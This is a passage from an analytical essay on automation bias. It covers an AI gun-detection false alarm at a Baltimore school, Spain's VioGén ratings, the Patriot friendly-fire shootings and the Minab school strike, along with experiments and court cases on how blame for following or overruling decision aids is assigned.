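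Omnilert's staff had looked at the image before anyone in the county did. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* quotes the company as saying that the image closely resembled a gun, and that staff verified it and passed it on within seconds. According to the lawsuit, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. The county's reviewers recognised the crisps and cancelled the alert within two minutes, overruling both the program and Omnilert's staff.

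The principal, however, had also received the alert. The district sends administrators these messages only for their information, and an automated system sent the same people a notice of the cancellation. According to the Baltimore Banner, Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general thought that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message. The principal said she had tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

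Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Any of them could have restarted the response by missing the second message. The report also became more alarming as it was passed on. The program flagged an object that might be a gun, and reviewers decided it was not one, but patrol officers were told of a person with a weapon. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that one officer told the students "AI is not the best". But the officers were responding to a call from a colleague, 15 minutes after other people had corrected the program's mistake.

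It is hard to say how much automation bias contributed. The principal studied the image herself, so she may have believed she saw a gun. The inspector general concluded that the program had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, while Omnilert said the lighting on the packet caused the alert. Either could also mislead a person. Still, the principal would not have been looking for a gun without the alert.

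The 90% rating cannot have been the chance that Allen was armed. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. (The New Republic describes the other 99% as false positives, but some may have been correct detections that needed no response, such as a police officer's pistol.) If one alert in 100 needs the police, sending them to every alert makes sense only if missing an armed person is more than 99 times as bad as sending armed officers to an unarmed one. Someone thinking of a school massacre might accept that ratio. But trained staff can settle most alerts in two minutes, so nobody has to choose between acting on every alert and ignoring them all.

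The program can also miss guns. CBS News reports that it did not detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. A camera cannot see through clothing, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that nobody is carrying a concealed weapon.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff twice a year, and having everyone use Omnilert's app so that they see alerts in the same format. The district said that principals had been trained before the program went live, but it had no attendance records to prove it. In TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), Omnilert said that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled, which is difficult to ensure when the alert and its cancellation are separate messages. If the cancellation replaced the picture on every phone,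 nobody could forward the alert without seeing that it had been cancelled.

### The ratings Spanish police rarely change

Officers using Spain's VioGén system have more time, and they receive its risk rating directly. Police have used the system since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer answers a set questionnaire about the assault, the suspect and the victim, and the program calculates a rating. Until 2025, ratings ran from "no appreciable risk" to "extreme". The rating determines how much protection the woman gets, from occasional contact with the police to a constant guard. Officers can raise the rating but cannot lower it.

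The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the program's rating in 95% of cases. Some of this may be deference, but the figure doesn't show how many officers checked the rating before accepting it. Officers should often agree with the rating anyway, because the program calculates it from their answers, and an officer who thinks a woman is in great danger will probably also report more signs of danger. The rules also don't allow officers to lower a rating, so the 95% includes any case in which the officer thought it was too high.

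The ratings can be badly wrong. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an official review had examined the killings of 98 women, 55 of whom had a rating of low or no appreciable risk. These figures do not show that the program is worse than an unaided officer. Most women in the system have low ratings, so many of the deaths would fall in that group even if each of those women faced a much smaller risk than the others. Protection may also have prevented some killings among women with high ratings.

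Murder is hard to predict because it is rare, even among women with open cases. Suppose that in one year 80,000 women have open cases and 20 of them will be killed. A program that correctly flagged 18 of the 20 and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest would flag about 4,000 women who would not be killed. An officer could follow its advice for an entire career without learning from experience whether it predicted murder well.

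In 2019 Spain added a second scale to its ratings, meant to identify cases that might end in a killing. VioGén 2, introduced in January 2025, abolished the "no appreciable risk" category, so every woman with an open case is now rated at least "low". If officers change only one rating in 20, raising the minimum should affect the protection women get more reliably than telling officers to be sceptical. But it does not help identify which women rated "low" are in mortal danger, and it spreads the same police officers over more women.

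### The Patriot shootings

Soldiers defending against a missile have far less time than a Spanish police officer filling in a questionnaire. The American Patriot system tracks objects in the air by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats, either automatically or with a soldier's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

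The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. As the aircraft began its descent, the Patriot computer classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The soldiers therefore believed it was heading for them.

The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The system also sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply. Certain power failures might not trigger a cockpit warning, and the two airmen did not know about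 the fault, so they had no reason to use the procedures for returning without a working transponder.

The Patriot crew lacked other ways to identify the aircraft. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. The unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

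The British inquiry reported that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study from the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may cover different parts of the event, and neither source explains the difference. The difference matters because the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. Following Graham's advice to use 59 seconds of an available minute might have saved the aircraft, but a crew that waited in the same way for a real missile might have been killed.

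The Patriot crews' training made them more likely to fire. The inquiry found that they learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they practised recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. An Army board criticised the training for its "rote drills". The airline pilots had a similar problem, handling familiar emergencies well and unfamiliar ones badly. The American investigation nevertheless found no negligence. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the crew had followed existing procedures and that nobody faced charges or discipline.

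Hawley attributes the shootings to automation bias, and traces that bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Tornado case is not a clear commission error because, although the crew trusted the system too much, their only independent check, the unanswered challenge, seemed to confirm the computer's classification.

Operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Hawley says that software upgrades never fully fixed the problem and that news of it did not reach training or operating procedures. The soldiers could not have learned from their own experience when to doubt the system. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had also strengthened confidence in it.

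### One wrong firing in five or six

In the second shooting, a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the aircraft's pilot died. American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the war. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes.

The same record looks very different when one counts the aircraft Patriot left alone. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine enemy missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot shot down two of those flights:

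2 / 41,000 ≈ 0.005%, or one flight in 20,500

Patriot could avoid hitting more than 99.99% of friendly flights and still hit a friendly aircraft in nearly one firing out of five, because there were so few enemy targets. The board estimated that Patriot units had observed friendly aircraft millions of times, since many units could see the same flight. A crew told only that the system almost never mistakes an aircraft for a missile would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what to do when it reported a missile.

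The board also praised the missile defence. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or casualties. It thought that heavy missile attacks would need a fast, largely automatic system, but that operating this way was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the identification system and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British reviewers wanted a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and a check of each aircraft's transponder after take-off.

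The Army followed up with new software and a coordination centre meant to give decision-makers a better view of the airspace. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley's team watched units train for a test of both. Soldiers completed the training events without reaching the required standard, and simulated shootings of friendly aircraft were still far too frequent in the test. Because of the inadequate training, the test was not a fair measure of the new equipment's value. It did show that soldiers were not yet able to exercise the greater human control that had been officially recommended.

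People can also be wrong when the machine is right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), contrasts Patriot with Aegis, a similar air-defence system on American warships. The Navy assigned several people to identify each aircraft and trained them to remember that parts of Aegis could fail. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes still shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

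The Vincennes crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had intelligence warnings of an attack. They seem to have seen what they expected to see. Two disasters in very different circumstances cannot show which service had the better policy, but they do show why "keep a human in control" is an incomplete instruction. The Patriot operators needed information that could reveal the computer's mistake, while the Vincennes crew had correct information and needed to take it in.

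### What is known about the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from a neighbouring military base by 2017. By 2018 the school had a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

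The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. United Nations investigators concluded in September that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The Pentagon began its own full investigation in March. Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not published it by late November.

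Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials. They told Bloomberg that the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. The wrong entry then went into Maven, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps commanders choose and manage targets. Its output included the site as a recommended target for the first day.

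The officials described two other changes that reduced the chance of catching the mistake. Staff had once spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut most of its teams for preventing civilian harm. The team at Central Command, which ran the strikes, went from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the school. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

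Some personnel allegedly relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. Officials could not explain this expectation. Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies.

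If the officials are right, some staff made an omission error, because they took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound. But the public evidence does not establish that, because it does not show who looked at the target, what they saw on the screen or what they would have done without Maven. People compiling a list by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 partly because American databases and maps had the wrong location for it, long before software like Maven existed.

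The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the reporting does not show that AI decided to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, says that humans kept the final authority over what to strike. Even if they did, that may offer little protection, because a commander who sees a site labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility has no reason to ask whether children are there.

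Speed matters whatever part Maven played. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. If one entry in 1,000 on the target list were wrong and nobody caught it, they would strike one wrong place on the first day and 13 within the month. Faster preparation allows more strikes, and somebody must check the site of each additional strike, so a force that speeds up preparation and cuts the staff who check sites will make more mistakes even if the software works perfectly.

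### Experiments on decisions to kill

Incidents rarely show what people would have decided without the advice. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants playing a drone operator saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or an ally, and then one of the pictures again without its mark. They said whether it showed an enemy or an ally, heard a robot's opinion and could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

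The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with participants, they reversed their identification in most cases, and about two-thirds of the time in the larger of the two experiments. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. When the robot agreed, they became more confident. How human the robot looked made only a modest difference.

The participants were university students and online volunteers, not soldiers. The experimenters had shown them pictures of children and of the destruction that air strikes cause, to make the choice feel serious, but nobody could die. Participants also had only a fading memory to check the robot against, so they are a poor comparison for the pilots who had five other signs of an engine fire in front of them, and a better one for the Patriot crew. Committing to an answer first seemed to protect doctors and pathologists, but it protected these participants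 very little. It may help only when people have good grounds for their first answer and can go back to them.

Experienced professionals may be warier of automated advice. In an experiment on close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, 37 operational pilots preferred human advice over AI advice more strongly than 37 student pilots did. Similarly, the most experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions least often.

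However, preferring human advice does not make someone able to spot bad advice. If the AI were more accurate than the human adviser, the preference would lead people to rely on the AI too little. It would also be useless if the human adviser were passing on a machine's output, as can happen when information goes through several people. The officers who came to Kenwood High School, for example, were acting on the word of colleagues they had good reason to trust.

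### AI advice on patrol

Companies are now building AI into the body cameras that police officers wear. Axon, which supplies cameras to many American police forces, sells a voice assistant that works through the camera and can translate conversations or answer officers' questions about department policy. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras with facial recognition, worn by about 50 officers. The officers did not receive matches during their shifts, and staff examined the results afterwards. The trial could therefore test how well the cameras recognised faces, but not how officers would respond to an alert that the person in front of them was dangerous.

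No known published study has tested giving officers live AI advice on using force, either on patrol or in a simulator. The Chicago trial changed how officers thought about a situation by training them beforehand rather than advising them at the scene. Nobody yet knows whether live AI advice would prevent more mistaken shootings than it caused.

The nearest evidence concerns ordinary radio messages. In an experiment published in 2020, Paul Taylor sent 306 American officers into the same simulated encounter, in which a man suddenly pulls a mobile phone from his pocket. Taylor varied at random what the dispatcher told them on the way:

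| Dispatcher's update | Officers who shot the man |
|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% |
| No update | 28% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |

A wrong message from a dispatcher more than doubled the share of officers who shot an unarmed man, while a correct one prevented most such shootings. The officers had about a second or less to identify the object, and the message largely determined what they thought they saw. An AI system that warned of a gun could have a similar effect, though officers might give its warning more or less weight than a dispatcher's.

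Both effects are large, so the wording of live advice matters as well as its accuracy. "Possible weapon, image unclear, reviewers say no" would have prepared the officers at Kenwood for a very different encounter. But a message that reports doubt is longer, and an officer already facing someone may hear only the word "weapon".

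## Who is held responsible, and how does that change the decision?

An officer who shoots a man because of a wrong message and a doctor who dismisses a correct alert may both have to defend their decisions in court. Professionals know this when they decide, so how blame is usually assigned can affect whether they follow an aid.

| | The aid was right | The aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person followed it** | Seldom any harm, so seldom a claim | Mock jurors are fairly lenient towards doctors. Police officers may have to show why they believed the alert |
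| **The person overruled it** | Mock jurors judge doctors most harshly here, above all if the aid advised the usual treatment | Seldom any harm, so seldom a claim, but the person may have had to justify disagreeing |

Courts mostly see cases in which a doctor harmed a patient by following an aid's wrong advice or rejecting its correct advice. When a doctor catches an aid's mistake, the patient is unharmed and nobody sues, so the doctor gets no credit in court.

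### Doctors in front of mock jurors

To win a malpractice case, a patient must generally show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the injury. That standard used to be what doctors customarily do, but courts increasingly ask what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. AI makes that question harder to answer. As Sánchez points out, it is not yet customary to use AI or negligent to do without it, so a doctor might be liable either for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice.

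In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge such a case. A doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

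Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints. They therefore asked German doctors as well as members of the public. Higher ratings mean less blame:

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
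|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed (AI wrong) | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, followed (AI wrong) | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, overruled (AI right) | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, overruled (AI right) | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one of the German doctors' averages as 60.07, an obvious slip for 6.07.)

All four groups judged the doctor most harshly for rejecting advice to give the standard dose, which meant going against both the AI and ordinary practice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the doctor had to go against one or the other, and the choice made little difference to how they were judged. Americans in 2020 slightly preferred the doctor who followed the AI, but none of the later groups showed a significant preference.

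Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 in three years, and nobody has established why. Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who finished their survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story, but the results held when they included them.

The German doctors' ratings depended significantly on whether the fictional doctor had followed the AI, but not on whether the patient had received the standard dose. This makes it doubtful that they gave weight to both the AI's advice and standard care, as Tacconelli and colleagues conclude all their groups did. With only 248 doctors, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the standard dose, but the results fit a simple preference for following the AI about as well as they fit that conclusion.

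Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied a more common kind of mistake. Their mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, leaving the patient with irreversible damage. The researchers randomly varied whether the hospital used AI and what the AI had found.

| AI's result | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it misses | 34% |
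| AI flagged the bleed | 73% |

When an AI had caught a bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist rose by 17 percentage points. When the AI had missed it too, the share fell by only six points, which was not a significant difference. The AI's miss helped the defence more when jurors learned what share of its negative results were wrong. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that such error rates made jurors "more radiologist friendly". The rates may have shown jurors that bleeds are hard to find, even for an AI.

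The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered to 282 mock jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in March 2026. In both versions of the case, the AI flagged the scan but the radiologist wrongly found nothing. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

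The extra reading did not help the patient in the story. Jurors credited the radiologist with visible care, but they may have been responding to the number of readings rather than to the independent first judgement. Hospitals have a better reason to want that judgement, since people who commit to an answer before seeing advice seem to follow wrong advice less often.

These ratings are reactions to short written stories. Real jurors hear opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another, and most claims settle before reaching a jury. The fictional doctors also had time to think, so the ratings are weak evidence of how jurors would treat someone who had only seconds to decide.

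### Protecting oneself or the patient

A radiologist who overrules an AI's warning takes a personal risk to spare the patient an unnecessary test. Suppose an AI flags 200 scans that look normal to the radiologist, and one of them shows a real bleed. Suppose missing a bleed is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up scan. Acting on all 200 flags would prevent 100 units of harm and cause 199, so patients as a group would be better off if the radiologist trusted their own reading. But a radiologist who wants to avoid blame will order all 200 follow-up scans, because patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan, while the one missed bleed could end in court with the AI's correct result as evidence.

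Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." This pressure leads to anxiety and extra tests for patients.

But custom can discourage doctors from following an AI's advice. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that American law gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm the standard treatment. If the AI recommends something unusual, giving the standard treatment is safer for the doctor even when the unusual one would be better for the patient. The mock jurors gave doctors little protection for choosing the standard treatment in that situation, but a judge might protect them by ending the case before it reaches a jury if they clearly met the standard of care.

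The experiments measured jurors' opinions, not whether doctors change their decisions as a result. There are some signs that professionals use aids to protect themselves from blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment programs could predict how offenders would behave but still preferred to use them because doing so reduced the professional risk of the decision. The paper also describes NarxCare, an American system that assesses patients' risk from prescription drugs. Doctors who prescribe outside its recommendations risk being marked as overprescribers, which could damage their reputations or even threaten their licences.

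In either case, the professional may follow the aid despite doubting it, so training them to question its output would do little good.

Sánchez reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. Doctors are advised to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system produced it. This record protects a doctor who had a good reason to disagree. But if the hospital requires a record only for disagreement, doctors can avoid the paperwork by accepting the recommendation.

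### What a police officer must be able to explain

American police officers are held to different tests, which come from the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. To stop somebody, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest a crime, though the probability can be well below 50%. An arrest requires stronger evidence, called probable cause. Any force must be objectively reasonable, meaning judges ask what a reasonable officer at the scene would have done knowing the same facts. An officer's good intentions do not make unreasonable force lawful.

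In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court settled how far back judges may look when they review a police shooting. Officer Roberto Felix had stopped a driver near Houston over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, Felix jumped onto its doorsill and, two seconds later, fired the first of two shots. The driver died. The lower courts had considered only those two seconds. The justices unanimously held that the review has no time limit, although the moment of the shooting will often matter most. They did not decide whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against the officer.

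The ruling should matter for officers who act on a decision aid, although the case did not involve one. A court can consider whether an officer passed up an earlier chance to check an alert, or heard that somebody had cancelled it. If nobody told the officer about the cancellation, it is not among the facts the officer knew.

The clearest example of a missed check comes from *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. One night in 2009, a camera on a police car misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and matched it to a stolen vehicle. The photograph was too blurred to read. The officers in the police car already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the number to dispatch in case a colleague nearby could act on it. The dispatcher confirmed that the number was wanted but said it belonged to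 a grey GMC truck, whereas Green was driving a burgundy Lexus.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard all this and saw that the first three characters of her plate matched. He followed her and waited behind her at a red light, but did not read the whole plate. At least four officers then pointed guns at her, and Kim handcuffed her. They checked the full number only after searching her and the car.

San Francisco trained its officers to check the plate by eye and confirm that the number was wanted, but had no rule about who should do the visual check. Kim apparently assumed that the officers in the camera car had done that check. A lower court found his assumption reasonable. The Ninth Circuit sent the question to a jury, noting that the wrong make and colour gave him a further reason to check. Both sides accepted that an unconfirmed match was not enough for a stop.

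Even a confirmed match does not justify every kind of stop. In the Ninth Circuit's *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), officers had made a high-risk stop of a suspected stolen car. The judges denied them qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *Ninth Circuit Opinion on Suspected Stolen Vehicle Stops*, officers therefore need a reason they can state for believing the occupants are armed or dangerous before they make such a stop.

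Courts elsewhere may demand less checking. In 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a stop in *United States v. Porter*. A plate reader had alerted an officer to a car linked to a man wanted for aggravated assault. The officer called dispatch and looked up the plate before stopping the car, and the alert was correct. The judges praised the officer's care but agreed with the trial court that the alert would have justified the stop by itself. Porter was trying to exclude evidence of an illegal weapon, not suing over a mistake, so the decision does not directly contradict *Green*.

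Wrong matches continue. *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026), from the campaigning law firm Institute for Justice, describes how officers held a couple in Arkansas at gunpoint in February 2026 while their six-week-old baby sat in the car. The firm's list shows that these errors recur, but not what share of alerts lead to them.

A person's confirmation of automated advice can protect an officer from liability even when it adds little evidence. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Detroit police arrested a woman named Woodruff for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Facial recognition had picked her out from video, police put her photograph in a line-up, and the victim chose it. The victim's choice was not independent of the facial recognition match, because the software selects people who look like the suspect and a witness may well choose the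 same wrong person. In August 2025 a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed the claim against the officer, because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

A lawsuit over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, has expanded from the officer to the city that employs him. A casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger, a lorry driver, to a man the casino had banned, and officer Richard Jager arrested him for trespassing. Killinger's driving licence had a different name. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* quotes Jager as saying that the software showed a "100% match" and that a reasonable person would conclude that one man was using two names. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Jager said he had made such arrests as many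 as hundreds of times, in line with department policy. In March 2026 a judge allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. The ruling does not find the city liable, but it lets his lawyers examine what the department taught its officers.

An officer who acts on an alert should therefore be able to say what they did to check it, or why there was no time, and how they interpreted anything that did not fit. They must separately explain why the danger justified the force. "The software does not testify," the police lawyer Eric Atstupenas told chiefs in Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026), warning them about AI-drafted reports, which may contain observations the officer never made. An officer can also falsely remember such observations, as the pilots in Mosier's experiment did, and may then have to explain why the body-camera video shows otherwise.

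### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over the system. She compares that operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them with little practice for that situation.

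Killinger's case began as Elish would expect, with a suit against a rookie officer who had not chosen the casino's software. Other cases fit less well, because sometimes even the nearest person escapes blame and nobody is held responsible for the harm. The Army disciplined nobody after a Patriot missile shot down the British Tornado, and Woodruff's claim against the officer failed.

This is one reason to insist that a person remain responsible. Jovchevski and colleagues add a moral reason. They argue that when a decision could kill somebody, the people it affects are owed a justification specific to their case. "The system is usually right" is not enough if the person who decided had evidence that it was wrong this time. A person is kept in charge to weigh the advice, and merely approving it defeats that purpose. Jovchevski and colleagues even think that an error made through such deference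 is more troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority to act.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In the weak form, the person never looks at it, as when Sergeant Kim failed to read the plate. This may be negligence. In the strong form, the person sees the evidence and follows the aid anyway, as Jager seems to have done when he explained away the name on the licence. The researchers regard the strong form as a surrender of the person's own judgement. They partly blame employers who demand long justifications for disagreeing with the aid, since this can teach staff to stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide.

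It is hard to tell surrender from good sense. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring can be rational when a system is far better than people at a task they cannot check. But their example of the strong form is the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, where a change of mind counts as bias only if it made the estimate worse. The pathologists replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 of 560 cases, which made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. They could not know at the time which changes would help, so the same willingness to defer produced both results. A fair judgement of any one expert would have to depend on what they had reason to believe when they decided.

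Elish's argument and this one conflict less than they appear to. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count a case as automation bias if the person could not practically have obtained the contrary evidence, for instance because of an unreasonable workload. Kim had the length of a red light to read seven characters, so it is fair to hold him responsible for not reading them. The Patriot crew went into action without the communications and codes they needed for a proper check, and the people who sent them had far more control than the crew did over whether the crew could catch the computer's mistake.

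### Does accountability make people check?

In Mosier's experiment with airline pilots, making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on how careful they were. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This correlation may arise because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

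Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment with students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who had to answer only for how well they tracked a target, or for nothing.

The results may differ because students start with nothing at stake, while airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, so an experimenter's request adds little. If so, threatening professionals with more blame is unlikely to help much, but changing what they are held accountable for might. A dispatcher whose managers measure only speed has a reason to neglect checking, as did the students who were held accountable for tracking.

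The effect of accountability also depends on what people know about their audience's views. In a 1999 review of research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking mainly when people know beforehand that they must explain their decision process to an audience whose views they do not know. When people know the audience's view, they tend to conform to it. A doctor who expects a jury to side with the AI may therefore respond to the threat of a lawsuit by following the AI more, rather than checking it more.

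Neither experiment shows how the fear of a real lawsuit affects professionals, or how accountability affects them when they have only seconds to decide. A pilot with 15 seconds' warning cannot check more, however responsible they feel. But organisations can hold people accountable for decisions made when there was time, such as who must confirm an alert and whether a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert. In San Francisco, it would have cost nothing to have a rule naming the officer who had to read the plate, and Kim would then have known whether it was his job.

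## How should an aid be tested before it is relied on?

A pilot or police officer may have seconds to judge an aid's advice, but the organisation that buys the aid can take months to find out how it fails. Suppliers usually advertise the aid's accuracy, which is only one of the three figures a buyer needs. The other two are how often people get a case right when the aid is right, and how often they do so when it is wrong:

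combined accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Here a is the aid's accuracy, r is the share of cases people get right when the aid is right, and w is the share they get right when it is wrong. If an aid is right in 95% of cases, with r at 97% and w at 20%, the aid and its users together are right in about 93% of cases. A second aid is right in only 90% of cases, but its errors are easier to spot, so r is 99% and w is 70%. Together, this aid and its users are right in about 96% of cases, although the aid is wrong twice as often as the first.

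Nobody can calculate r and w from the aid's accuracy, because r and w depend on the display, the training and the time available. Good results on old data can therefore mislead. Festor and colleagues cite an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past records but made patients' outcomes worse when hospitals used it. The Copenhagen program beat dispatchers on recordings, but showing dispatchers its alerts made little difference.

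### Running the aid in silence

The safest way to start is to run the aid alongside ordinary work and hide its output from everyone making decisions. Testers later compare that output with what the staff did and with what turned out to be true. This kind of test is harder than one on tidy archives because the aid must run on current equipment and with missing data. It can expose faults like the wrong inputs that distorted the risk scores in Allegheny County.

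Silent running measures false alarms well because ordinary cases are plentiful. Copenhagen's centre handled about 10,500 calls a month, enough to estimate a false alert rate of 2.6% to within about 0.3 percentage points. Missed events take much longer to count if the event is rare. Testers also have to follow up cases that nobody thought serious at the time. If the aid flags a patient whom the doctors send home and nobody follows up, testers may record a true alert as false.

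This silent stage shows how well people perform without the aid, and it gives testers a collection of the aid's real mistakes to use in a simulator. It does not show how people will respond to the aid, because a silent aid cannot influence them.

### Planting the errors

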